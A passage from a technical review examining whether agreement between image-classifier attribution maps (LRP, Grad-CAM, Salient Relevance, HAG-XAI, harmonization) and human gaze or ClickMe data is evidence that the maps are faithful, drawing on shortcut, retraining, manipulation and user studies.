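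Some judgements also depend on cues that have no particular location, such as the lighting of a whole scene. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, raise this problem for judgements of whether an image looks real, and add that gaze may follow conspicuous details unrelated to the judgement. Experimenters can test more directly which parts of a picture people use by covering some of them and checking whether viewers still recognise it.

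### An edge detector that matches gaze

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without running the classifier, so its output cannot explain a classification. On the horse photograph, the edge map would still be bright on the horse, the rider and the trailer, and it would probably match gaze better than chance. Replacing the horse classifier with a furniture classifier would change neither the edge map nor its agreement with gaze.

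A map can match human gaze without being faithful to the network. Guided Backpropagation keeps tracing outlines when a network's upper layers are random, yet it agreed best with people in the experiments of Langlois and colleagues. An unfaithful map can also match gaze because the picture has a single object in the middle, or because the similarity measure gives high scores to blank maps.

The more often uninformative maps match human gaze, the less a match shows that a method is faithful. Suppose a researcher thinks a method is equally likely to be faithful or to merely trace edges. If faithful maps reach a certain score for agreement with gaze on 80% of images and edge maps reach it on 70%, one such match should raise the researcher's confidence that the method is faithful from 50% to only 53%. If edge maps reached that score on 10% of images, the same match would raise confidence to 89%.

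### A classifier that read a source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment contradicting the premise that the network uses what people use. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people nearby. The researchers used LRP to compare two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses very accurately.

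For some horse photographs, the deep network's relevance map was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, which contained a line of text giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a source tag, and the tag was distinctive of that class. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing this.

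The researchers then edited photographs to test whether the classifiers relied on the tag. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score fell sharply, but the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

A faithful map of this classifier's decision on a tagged photograph has to differ from the gaze of people identifying the animal, who might glance at the tag because text attracts the eye but would not need it. A researcher who ranked attribution methods by their agreement with human gaze would therefore prefer a map that closely matched the gaze but was wrong about the classifier.

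The Fisher vector classifier is not a convolutional network, but the deep network in the same study also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers' software had padded the borders of the photographs. In pictures of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a cue. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. People looking at the original photograph could not have seen the padding, so a map of their gaze could not have confirmed a relevance map that correctly highlighted it.

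The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it only with a program that groups a class's relevance maps by similarity. The same program sorted the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horses into four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. One classifier can therefore agree with gaze on some images of a class and ignore the animal on others, and an average agreement score would not show the difference.

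### Three causes of disagreement

A mismatch with gaze does not prove that a network has learned a shortcut. In one of Shen's examples, a vision-language model had to name the type of tennis court in a picture. The human attention map centred on the player, while the model's map highlighted the orange surface and the court lines, and the model correctly answered that the court was clay. In another example, people concentrated on a boat, while the model's map highlighted the oars and the splash, which show the boat's direction more clearly. In both cases the model's cues were valid, and arguably better suited to the question than the places people had marked.

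The map itself can also be wrong. To separate these possibilities, a researcher can alter the bright region and run the network again. If the score hardly changes, the map may be wrong, or the network may have a second cue that is sufficient by itself. If the score falls, the region mattered, but the cue may not accompany the class in new photographs. Clay courts will still have orange surfaces, for example, whereas the source tags on photographs of horses will not persist. A heat map cannot show whether a cue will remain reliable, because that depends on the photographs the network is used to classify.

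### Equally accurate networks with different maps

The two horse classifiers show that a model can be accurate without using the same information as a person, and even training the same network twice can change its maps. Agreement with gaze would be a reasonable test of a network's maps if a task could be done in only one way, because a network as accurate as a person would then have to use the same information.

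Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks while changing only details such as the order of the training images or the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid in the lungs, accuracy varied by only about one percentage point. To compare the maps, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a given map. If this classifier has an accuracy $M$, then

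$$\text{consistency}=1-2\,|M-0.5|$$

If the classifier can only guess, its accuracy is 50%, which gives a consistency of 100%. On handwritten digits, the classifier correctly distinguished the maps of four retrained convolutional networks about 97.5% of the time, which gives a consistency of 5%. The neural networks averaged about 33% consistency, compared with 94% for support vector machines, an older method whose training is less random.

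These percentages exaggerate how different the maps look. If one network's maps were always slightly brighter in one corner pixel, the classifier could separate them perfectly from the other network's maps, and the consistency would be zero. Watson and colleagues wanted a measure that detects small changes, so their result shows that the maps differ systematically, but not by how much. They used two attribution methods other than LRP and Grad-CAM.

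Re Depaolini and Hasson compared maps more directly. They took six networks already trained on photographs, kept their weights fixed, and added a small trainable part that predicts how authentic people find AI-generated images, using ratings of 1,367 images by 25 people. Two of the networks, DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins, predicted the ratings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.62. The researchers estimated that noise in the ratings limits any model to a correlation of about 0.82.

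Retraining the added part ten times gave similar Grad-CAM maps for each network, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. Maps from different networks agreed much less. For maps made by covering small squares of the image, the average correlation between networks was close to zero, except between the two VGG networks, where it was 0.35. Some of this disagreement may come from the fine detail of those maps, which makes high correlations hard to reach. But agreement between networks was weak with all three attribution methods the researchers tried.

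The researchers call this non-identifiability, because predicting human judgements successfully does not identify which explanation of those judgements is right. If several networks predict people's judgements equally well but their maps highlight different places, there is no reason to treat any one network's maps as showing what people use. The study concerns ratings rather than gaze, but the same reasoning applies to a network that classifies as accurately as people do.

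Two networks can also use the same part of an image for different reasons, so shared locations do not imply shared processing. Both VGG networks in this study predicted authenticity moderately well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.56. Controlling for people's separate ratings of image quality reduced the correlations to 0.01 and 0.03, so these networks were tracking quality rather than authenticity. A bright patch on a badly drawn hand would look the same whether the network had responded to blurred pixels or to an impossible finger. The VGG maps were also among the most stable across training runs, at 0.99, so a map can be consistent without marking the cue people use.

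### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers often use deletion and insertion tests to measure faithfulness without human data. A deletion test covers an image's pixels in order, starting with the pixels with the highest scores on the map, and records the class probability after each step. The result is the average of these probabilities, also called the area under the curve. An insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. With a good map, the probability should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

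Suppose an image has four patches, and the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.9. Covering the patches one by one in the order given by a map lowers the probability to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the area under the probability curve is 0.30. Covering them in the opposite order might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, for an area of 0.70. A lower area indicates a better map.

The best-known weakness of these tests is that the covering itself may lower the network's confidence, because half-covered photographs are unlike the training images, as are blurred photographs with sharp patches. The tests also use only the order of the pixels, as Zhukov and colleagues note, so a map that gives 97% of the relevance to one patch can get the same result as a map that spreads it almost evenly. When cues are redundant, a map that correctly marks all of them may do badly at first. For example, if the network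 can recognise a horse from either the animal or the trailer, covering only one of them changes little.

The source-tag experiment largely avoided the problem of unnatural images. Most photographs of horses have no tag, so a picture without one is an ordinary input for the classifier, and a car with a small line of text in the corner is barely more unusual. Researchers can rarely make such clean changes, because they first have to know what the cue might be.

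Shen's experiment with a vision-language model contains an awkward result for deletion and insertion tests. Shen included the maps of human attention alongside those of six attribution methods, and measured the areas over the first 30% of the image patches:

| Map | Rank correlation with human maps | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
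| Attention weights combined across layers | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| Shen's method | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human attention | not applicable | 0.589 | 0.502 |

The human maps had the best results in both tests, although they contain no information about the model. Shen treats them as an approximation to an ideal explanation. A simpler reading is that the model happened to need the same regions as people to answer most of these questions, so maps of those regions described it accurately. The same maps would have failed on a model that relied on a shortcut. Good results in these tests therefore show that the highlighted regions matter to one model on one set of images, but not that the method would still be right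 about a model that works differently from people, which is when users most need an explanation.

In the same table, the two methods closest to the human maps also did best in both tests, and the other four ranked in a similar order on agreement and on the tests. For this model and these questions, agreement with people was a fairly good guide to faithfulness.

### A comparison of gaze-based and gaze-free scores

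Zhukov and colleagues asked whether a score that needs no gaze data could replace agreement with gaze. They chose stability, which is how much a map changes when someone slightly distorts the image. If $e_x$ is the map of an image $x$ and $e_{x'}$ is the map of a distorted copy $x'$, the score is the largest value of this ratio among the copies:

$$L_x=\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert e_x-e_{x'}\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

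In one study, researchers distorted 50 photographs with noise, blur, and changes of brightness and perspective, and used Grad-CAM and two related methods to make relevance maps for a ResNet50 classifier. The correlation between the maps' stability and their agreement with human gaze ranged from −0.01 to 0.93, depending on the distortion, the method, the similarity measure and whether the network still classified the image correctly. They concluded that stability can replace gaze data when none are available, except when the brightness changes.

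The direction of the correlation makes this conclusion doubtful. A high $L_x$ means that a small change in the image causes a large change in the map. A positive correlation therefore means that maps with better agreement tend to be less stable, the opposite of what the researchers wanted to show. If both scores fall as the distortion gets stronger, that alone will make them correlate.

Even a clear negative correlation would not have linked agreement with gaze to faithfulness, because $L_x$ measures stability, which is a different property. A map that shows the same central blob for every image is perfectly stable ($L_x = 0$) and agrees with gaze fairly well, but it explains nothing about the network.

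### Maps changed at will

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attribution map can change completely while the image and the network's output stay almost the same. They chose a target map $h^t$ and searched for an altered image $x'$ that makes this quantity small:

$$\lVert h(x')-h^t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2$$

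Here $h$ is the attribution map, $g$ is the network's output and $x$ is the original image. The first term moves the map towards the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. After a few thousand small adjustments, a photograph of a dog had the attribution map of a cat. In another example, the map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

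The researchers did this with VGG-16 and six attribution methods, including LRP with the positive-only rule, on 100 images per method. The changes were hardly visible, and the network classified every altered image as before. Its outputs typically changed by about 0.001. Three other networks gave similar results.

For gradient maps, the explanation is the shape of the surface formed by all images with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it turns quickly where the surface bends sharply. In two dimensions, the surface could be a circle with a radius of 0.01. Moving a quarter of the way round it covers a distance of only 0.016 and leaves the output unchanged, but turns the gradient by 90 degrees. ReLUs make such surfaces angular, with sharp bends at the corners.

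The proposed remedy is to replace each ReLU with a smoother function while computing the map, which limits how sharply the surface can bend. This largely restored the original maps and made the methods harder to manipulate. However, the map then describes a slightly different network from the one that made the decision.

The method accepts any target, so someone could alter a photograph to make its attribution map closely match a map of human fixations, without changing the network or its answer. Probably nobody altered the photographs in the gaze studies, so the experiment is no reason to reject their results. But it does show that agreement with human gaze is not a safeguard when someone has a motive to deceive, such as a company that has to show an auditor that its classifier uses the right part of a scan.

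### Whether relevance maps help people predict a network

A map can be faithful and look sensible without helping its users. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether LRP maps help people predict what a VGG-16 network will do. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, saw 14 new photographs and predicted whether the network would report a cat or a horse in each. They could consult 12 similar photographs with the network's answers, and half of the participants also saw relevance maps of these examples.

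Participants who saw maps predicted correctly in 60.7% of cases, and those who did not in 55.1%. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction in 14 photographs. The maps did not make participants more confident. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have been right in 71% of cases. Participants could not have known that, but their lower scores show how little they had learned about the network.

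Participants were worst at predicting the network's mistakes. Overall, their predictions were right for 79.4% of the photographs in which the network correctly found the animal, 46.9% of those in which it reported an animal that was not there, and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. For participants who saw maps, the figures for the two kinds of mistake appear to be 49.2% and 43.8%. If so, nearly all the benefit of the maps came from the network's mistakes, especially the animals it missed, for which participants without maps would have been right about 30% of the time. The researchers warn that their design does not allow firm conclusions about separate kinds of outcome.

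The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network responded to. Among those who saw maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a heat map can highlight, such as legs or outlines, compared with 54.6% among those who did not. Participants without maps more often mentioned the background, colour or lighting, which may also have affected the network but are hard to show on a map. The researchers had chosen LRP partly because people in a pilot study preferred its clear outlines. They used the LRP rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which produces maps that hardly differ between classes in a deep network, so another rule might have helped more.

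### Where agreement is useful

Agreement with gaze has uses that don't depend on either inference. A doctor who can't relate a heat map to anything in the scan will not be able to act on it. If two maps do equally well in tests of faithfulness, it makes sense to show the one that is easier to read. Choosing a map for readability before testing its faithfulness is dangerous, because people will then trust it without good reason.

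Low agreement can also help researchers decide which images to inspect. Sorting the horse photographs by how well the Fisher vector classifier's maps matched gaze would have put many of those with tags near the bottom. Shen gives a similar example, in which a model named a ceiling lamp as the source of light in a room, and its map was bright on the lamp and almost dark on the sunlit window. Sorting by agreement is useful as long as the lowest-ranked images contain more faults than a random sample, even if some have none. It will miss shortcuts on the object itself, such as a mark on the horse's saddle, because the map and people's gaze coincide there.

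Vision scientists have a stronger use for agreement. If a network is supposed to model human vision, they can use its maps to make predictions and test them on people. In masking experiments, Langlois and colleagues tested people with networks' maps and networks with human maps. These experiments provide stronger evidence than a correlation because they change what the viewer or the network receives. Re Depaolini and Hasson also want to use networks to study people, but they consider attribution maps alone to be only weak evidence about how human judgement works.

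### When agreement becomes evidence

Agreement with human gaze is evidence that a relevance map is faithful to the network only if an unfaithful map would probably not have agreed as well. The map therefore has to score higher than a centred blob, an edge map and a map from the same network with random weights. The images also have to contain more than one prominent object, because otherwise almost any map will match gaze.

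A better test uses photographs in which the possible cues are in different places. For the horse classifier, a researcher could collect pictures of horses alone, trailers alone, and both together, and ask viewers whether each contains a horse. The researcher could then edit out the trailers while keeping the pictures natural-looking. If the "horse" score stays the same without the trailer and falls without the horse, the network relies on the animal. A map that matches gaze in these pictures is then right about the network, and the editing experiment shows this independently of the gaze data.

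Even so, the attribution method might only be following the most prominent object. The researcher can test this by training a second network that is known to rely on trailers and applying the same method to it. If the method is faithful, its maps should move to the trailer and agree less with gaze. If they stay on the horse, the earlier agreement was not evidence that the method is faithful.

Concluding that a network sees as people do requires more evidence. The method has to pass these tests first, and the human data have to show what people need for the task. Covering parts of the pictures shows this better than tracking gaze does. The agreement should also appear in several networks trained from different starting points, since one match may be an accident of training. Finally, the network and people should respond alike when experimenters change what is at the shared location, for example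 by keeping the horse's outline and replacing its coat with another texture. If people still see a horse but the network no longer classifies the picture as one, they were relying on different features of the same location.

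## Reshaping relevance maps with saliency models and human data

Some researchers have used models of human vision, or data from people, to change attribution maps instead of judging them. Li and colleagues passed a relevance map through a saliency prediction algorithm to produce the Salient Relevance (SR) map. Others have adjusted explanations until they resembled human attention, or trained networks to rely on the parts of an image that people consider important.

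### From scattered pixels to regions

Li and colleagues objected that LRP maps mark scattered pixels, and that a viewer often cannot tell which object these pixels belong to. They argued that people recognise things by regions rather than by single pixels, so an explanation should show regions. They chose the context-aware saliency algorithm of Goferman and colleagues because it keeps an object together with its immediate surroundings.

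The program takes the probability of the network's top class, sets the other classes to zero and propagates the probability back to the pixels with LRP. It then runs the context-aware algorithm on the relevance map as if it were a photograph, at full, half and quarter size, with a threshold of 0.8 for attended points. Each image takes 40 to 200 seconds, most of it spent on the saliency step.

Li and colleagues display the SR map over outlines that a standard edge detector finds in the photograph. The outlines help a reader see which object is bright in the map, but they contain no information about the network.

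The first example from Li and colleagues is a photograph of a grand piano that AlexNet classified correctly. The relevance map was bright on the piano and on many pixels above it, whereas the SR map was bright only on the piano. They considered this an improvement because they assumed that a network recognising a piano must use pixels on the piano. That assumption would be wrong for a network that had learned to associate pianos with concert halls, and the discarded pixels would then be the interesting ones.

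### What Li and colleagues read from the maps

Another photograph shows a man with a horse and, further back, a horse trailer. AlexNet classified the image as "sorrel", a breed name taken from the colour of the coat. When the saliency algorithm was run on the photograph itself, the horse, the man and the trailer all stood out, but the SR map showed only the horse and the man's hair. Li and colleagues suggested that the hair was bright because its colour and texture resembled the horse's, and concluded that people and the network concentrate on different objects. They did not include the unfiltered relevance map for this picture, so readers cannot check whether LRP had assigned relevance to the trailer before the filter was applied.

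Li and colleagues also used SR maps to explain why VGG-16 has a lower error rate on ImageNet than AlexNet (27% against 42.9%). AlexNet classified an image of a red bus in front of buildings as "cinema", and its SR map was bright on both the bus and the buildings. VGG-16 correctly classified the image as "coach", and its SR map was bright only on the bus. They inferred that AlexNet had mistaken the bus for the illuminated sign above a cinema entrance, and that it generally fails to separate objects.

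That inference needs a comparison with pictures that AlexNet classified correctly. AlexNet got all nine of the pictures they discuss wrong, and VGG-16 got them all right. If AlexNet's maps also spread over several objects when its answers are correct, the spread does not explain its errors. The two maps of the bus also explain different answers, so part of the difference between them may come from the class rather than the network.

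Li and colleagues gave the opposite explanation for VGG-16's own mistakes, concluding that the network detects a single object and ignores the context. In one picture labelled "gray wolf", a wolf in the centre runs from an ox at the edge. VGG-16 classified the picture as "ox", and its SR map was bright only on the ox. But a map for "ox" should be bright on the ox whether or not the network also detected the wolf. A second map, for "gray wolf", could have shown which features supported that label.

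Their comparison of VGG-16 with VGG-Face is more convincing. The two networks have the same structure, but VGG-Face was trained on 2.6 million pictures of faces. For a photograph of a girl holding a puppy, VGG-16's SR map was bright on the puppy's face, while VGG-Face's was bright on the girl's. The photograph and the filter were the same, so the difference must come from the networks and the classes they recognise. Unlike a predicted saliency map of the photograph, an SR map therefore keeps some information about the network.

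### A test with the filter on both sides

Li and colleagues ran a numerical test on AlexNet with 500 ImageNet photographs. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare each relevance map and each SR map with a reference map. The SR map's score was on average 1.70 times the relevance map's. SSIM rose from 0.276 to 0.504 for a picture of a parachute, and from 0.049 to 0.083 for one of a rabbit half hidden in bushes.

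SSIM rose by 0.228 for the parachute and only 0.034 for the rabbit, but the ratios are similar, at 1.83 and 1.69. Li and colleagues chose the ratio because SSIM varied so much between pictures. The ratio doesn't show how similar the maps typically were, and a few pictures with scores close to zero could have a large effect on the average.

The larger problem is that the reference contains no human gaze data. Li and colleagues made it by running the same context-aware saliency algorithm on the photograph. They called it a gold standard because, they argued, saliency algorithms reproduce human perception, but the algorithm's designers had said their aim differed from predicting where people look.

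The SR map and the reference are therefore both outputs of the same filter, while the relevance map is not. The filter turns speckled input into smoother maps with a few bright areas. SSIM is high where two maps share a dark background and low where there is noise, so filtering the relevance map could raise its SSIM even if the map contained little information about AlexNet.

Li and colleagues also count both high and low similarity to the reference in favour of the SR map. In the 500-image test, they treat a higher score as success. With the horse and the wolf, they treat a difference between the SR map and the same kind of reference as a discovery about the network. They attribute the rabbit's low score to the reference, which was cluttered with bushes that the network had supposedly ignored.

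A few additional runs would show how much of the 1.70 comes from the filter. Each would keep the saliency algorithm and the reference and change only the map that goes into the filter:

- *Random noise.* If filtering noise also multiplies its SSIM by about 1.7, the filter alone can produce the published result.
- *A relevance map from AlexNet with random weights.* Only an improvement beyond this one could come from what AlexNet learned.
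- *A relevance map for another class.* If the map for "teapot" improves as much on the piano photograph as the map for "grand piano", the improvement has little to do with the decision.

Blurring the original relevance map would be a useful fourth comparison, because it would show whether the saliency algorithm adds anything to simple smoothing.

### What the filter can remove

The saliency algorithm measures how much a patch of the relevance map differs from similar patches, not how much relevance it contains. Suppose the score for "horse" is 5 in the invented photograph of the woman on the horse. The trailer covers 100 patches with a relevance of 0.03 each, for a total of 3. The horse's head covers 10 patches with very uneven relevance, for a total of 2.

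The trailer's patches are nearly identical, so their mean dissimilarity to their closest matches might be 0.05, which gives them a saliency of $1-e^{-0.05}=0.05$. If the mean for the head is 2, its saliency is $1-e^{-2}=0.86$, above the threshold of 0.8. The trailer is at a distance of 0.4 from the head, which lowers its saliency further, to 0.03. It is therefore almost black on the SR map, although it supplied 60% of the score.

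A real shortcut could disappear in the same way. The aeroplane classifier studied by Lapuschkin and colleagues relied on plain blue padding along the image borders. If its relevance was spread evenly over the padding, the filter would probably suppress it, but a small source tag in a corner would probably remain because it would stand out.

Li and colleagues report no deletion test. For the piano, such a test would mask the pixels that LRP marked above the instrument and that the filter removed. The filter would have removed noise if the score for "grand piano" hardly changed, and evidence if it clearly fell.

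The filter may also be less necessary than the examples suggest. Li and colleagues give the epsilon rule as their LRP formula, and combining it with other rules would reduce the noise while keeping the map based on the network's calculation.

An SR map can still serve as a readable summary of where relevance stands out, especially when shown beside the original relevance map. Its values no longer add up to the class score, so they can't give the share of a decision that came from the trailer. Summing the original relevance in each region would give such shares without a model of human vision.

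### Explanations adjusted to human attention

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, adjusted attribution maps to recorded gaze. Their method, HAG-XAI, starts from the same ingredients as Grad-CAM, the feature maps $A^k$ and the gradient of the class score $y$, but it learns how to combine them. For a classifier, the map is

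$$S=G_2 * \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \big(G_1 * \varphi_\alpha(\tfrac{\partial y}{\partial A^k})\big)\odot \varphi_\beta(A^k)\Big)$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are blurs, and $\odot$ multiplies two grids cell by cell. The function $\varphi$ multiplies positive values by one learned number and negative values by another. The method has only eight numbers to learn: two for the gradient, two for the feature maps, and a width and a strength for each blur. Training adjusts them to make the maps resemble human attention maps as closely as possible.

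For classification, Liu and colleagues used 144 ImageNet pictures and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and Xception. The gaze data came from people who either named the object or explained why the picture showed it. HAG-XAI raised the Pearson correlation with human maps in every case, and the correlation exceeded 0.7 for the gaze of people giving explanations. Its maps did slightly worse than existing methods in deletion and insertion tests of faithfulness, except in the insertion test on Xception.

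Liu and colleagues had expected this trade-off. The human maps were less faithful explanations of the two classifiers than Grad-CAM maps were. The researchers inferred that people and these networks use partly different features, so making a map more like human attention makes it less faithful to the network. Maps from the gaze of people giving explanations were more faithful than those from people naming the object. Explaining gives people a reason to look at everything relevant, even after they have seen enough to name the object.

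The result was different for object detection, in which a model has to find every object of certain kinds in a picture and mark its position. Liu and colleagues tested two detectors, YOLO-v5s and Faster R-CNN, on street scenes in which participants had searched for vehicles. In most comparisons, the human maps were more faithful to the detectors than existing attribution maps, and HAG-XAI improved both plausibility and faithfulness. The exception was the deletion score for Faster R-CNN, which they considered unreliable because that detector's original maps were fragmented.

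They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In this table, higher is better in every column, because their deletion score measures how far the detector's confidence falls:

| Detector and version of the method | Correlation with human maps | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-v5s, no learned parts | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.448 |
| YOLO-v5s, learned blur only | 0.668 | 0.081 | 0.561 |
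| YOLO-v5s, complete method | 0.691 | 0.084 | 0.566 |
| Faster R-CNN, no learned parts | 0.535 | 0.056 | 0.776 |
| Faster R-CNN, learned blur only | 0.640 | 0.132 | 0.669 |
| Faster R-CNN, complete method | 0.720 | 0.129 | 0.670 |

For YOLO-v5s, the blur alone accounted for 93% of the gain in correlation and 95% of the gain in the insertion score. For Faster R-CNN, the insertion score was slightly better with the blur alone than with the complete method. The original maps were apparently too speckled, and the gaze data provided a suitable amount of smoothing. A researcher might find an equally good blur without human data by maximising the faithfulness scores on a set of training pictures. Comparing that blur with the one based on gaze data would show whether human attention contributed anything beyond the amount of smoothing.

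Other results also suggest that the two standards are only weakly related. Across individual street scenes, the correlation between a map's similarity to human attention and its insertion score was 0.09 for Faster R-CNN and 0.18 for YOLO-v5s. The correlation with the deletion score was not distinguishable from zero. On 5,000 images from another dataset, HAG-XAI still scored slightly better than ordinary Grad-CAM on both insertion (0.133 against 0.109) and deletion (0.756 against 0.741).

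Training also changed what the maps mean. For both detectors, the learned numbers turned negative gradients into positive values, so evidence against an object can brighten the map just as evidence for it does.

The correlation of 0.7 cannot count as evidence that the detectors use the same regions as people, because the training aimed for similarity to human maps. Liu and colleagues measured it on new pictures, so it does show that eight numbers fitted to one set of pictures also work on another. The faithfulness scores are more informative, because the training did not use them. Liu and colleagues also suggest using HAG-XAI to simulate human attention maps for judging other methods, but this would favour methods that combine gradients and feature maps in a similar way.

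### Training networks on the parts people choose

In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that attribution maps helped real users find biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. One possible reason he considers is that the networks' features are too unlike human ones for a map to make sense of them. If so, researchers should change the network rather than the attribution method.

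Doing so requires data on which parts of a picture people need, and gaze shows this only indirectly. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) introduced a game called Clicktionary, in which one player uncovers parts of a picture until a second player recognises the object. The parts that players chose were only weakly associated with VGG-16's LRP maps, and at best weakly associated with saliency maps, whether from people or models. This also weakens the case for the SR map, because it suggests that neither of the maps it combines shows what people use to recognise an object.

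*Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) replaced the second player with a network because finding pairs of players was slow. In the resulting game, ClickMe, a player sees a picture and its category and paints over the most informative parts, while the network classifies the picture from those parts alone. The 1,235 participants produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet pictures. In pictures of animals, they nearly always painted the face.

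To test whether these parts are enough for recognition, an experiment gave 120 other people about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture contained an animal. When the visible parts came from ClickMe maps, accuracy stopped improving once 6% of the pixels were visible. With free-viewing maps from SALICON, accuracy did not reach that level until the whole picture was visible. ClickMe maps are therefore a better standard than free-viewing data for a network that classifies objects.

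Linsley and colleagues added an attention module to ResNet-50 and trained it to classify pictures and reproduce the ClickMe maps at the same time. If $R$ is the human map and $A^l$ is the module's activity in layer $l$, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_l\left\lVert \frac{R}{\lVert R\rVert}-\frac{A^l}{\lVert A^l\rVert}\right\rVert$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ measures classification errors, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the human maps. The next table shows the results on new pictures. A map score of 100 means that the network's map agrees with a player's as well as another player's does:

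| Network | Classification error | Map score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 43.6 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary features trained on ClickMe maps | 61.3% | 31.2 |
| With attention module, no human maps | 53.9% | 64.2 |
| With attention module, trained on rectangles around the painted parts | 58.1% | 76.4 |
| With attention module, trained on ClickMe maps | 49.3% | 88.6 |

The errors are high because these networks learned from only part of ImageNet. The similarity scores also have a baseline above zero. Two players' maps of the same picture had an average correlation of 0.58, and maps of two different pictures had an average correlation of 0.18. A human map of the wrong picture would therefore score about 31, the same as the ResNet-50 whose ordinary features the researchers had trained on ClickMe maps.

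ClickMe training reduced the error by 4.6 percentage points. On the full ImageNet collection, where 16% of the images had ClickMe maps, it reduced the error by 1.1 points, from 27.3% to 26.2%. Training on rectangles raised the map score by 12 but also raised the error by 4 points, so making a network's attention more like people's does not by itself make it more accurate.

The lower error is better evidence than the map score that ClickMe maps taught the network something useful, because the map score was part of the training goal. Linsley and colleagues also applied the two networks with attention modules to 2,055 pictures from another collection. The attention maps overlapped with the outlines of the animals and vehicles by 0.26 after ClickMe training and by 0.03 without it. This shows that the training carried over to new kinds of picture, but not how much later layers used the highlighted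 features.

### Harmonization

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to gradient saliency maps, which every network has. They first compared the maps of 84 networks with ClickMe maps. On a scale where 100% is the agreement between two groups of people, the best network reached 38%. Among the most accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 85.8% of pictures correctly but reached only 22% on this scale.

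Fel and colleagues included a baseline that most gaze studies lack. They used the average of all ClickMe maps, which is brightest near the middle, as the prediction for every picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people better than this fixed map did. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so some of the low agreement may come from the attribution method rather than from the networks using unusual features.

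Their training method, called harmonization, penalizes differences between the network's gradient map and the human map at several resolutions. Before the comparison, it rescales both maps to the same mean and spread and keeps only the values above the mean. Agreement rose in all four networks they trained. For a vision transformer, it rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy improved by 4%.

Because the harmonized network was trained on human maps, its agreement of 72.6% measures how well that training worked on new pictures, not whether the network independently came to use the same features as people. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses ClickMe maps and the procedure of Fel and colleagues to benchmark how human-like networks are, which is reasonable for networks that never trained on such maps.

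High agreement after such training also does not guarantee that the network has stopped using other cues. Suppose the "horse" score is $h+\min(t,1)$, where $h$ is the evidence from the horse and $t$ the evidence from the trailer. If $t$ is 4, a small change in the trailer leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient map is dark there, but removing the trailer would lower the score by 1. Training that penalises gradients on the trailer could therefore produce a network that still relies on the trailer but whose gradient map does not show it.

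Fel and colleagues compared networks with people in an experiment that did not depend on maps of the trained networks. They showed 199 people pictures in which between 1% and 100% of the important pixels were visible, and asked whether each contained an animal. They gave the networks the same pictures and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of these pixels became visible. Harmonized networks, especially the transformer, resembled people more closely than other networks did, although they had not been trained to match people on this task.

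That result is stronger evidence than the maps because it concerns what the networks do. But it is not completely independent, because Clicktionary maps determined which pixels were visible. A network that has learned to rely on the parts people choose has an advantage when only those parts are visible. Removing trailers, source tags and other known shortcuts would test whether the network had also stopped using the rest of the picture.

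A filter such as SR or HAG-XAI doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions. If the classifier mistook trailers for horses before, it still does, and a more plausible map can only make the mistake harder to notice. Harmonization retrains the network, so it can change the decisions, and a researcher can check whether they improved by counting errors on pictures of trailers without horses. But a harmonized network's map is not evidence about the original network, so a hospital can't use it to learn why its present classifier made a particular diagnosis.

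### Monkey neurons and a transformer trained on gaze

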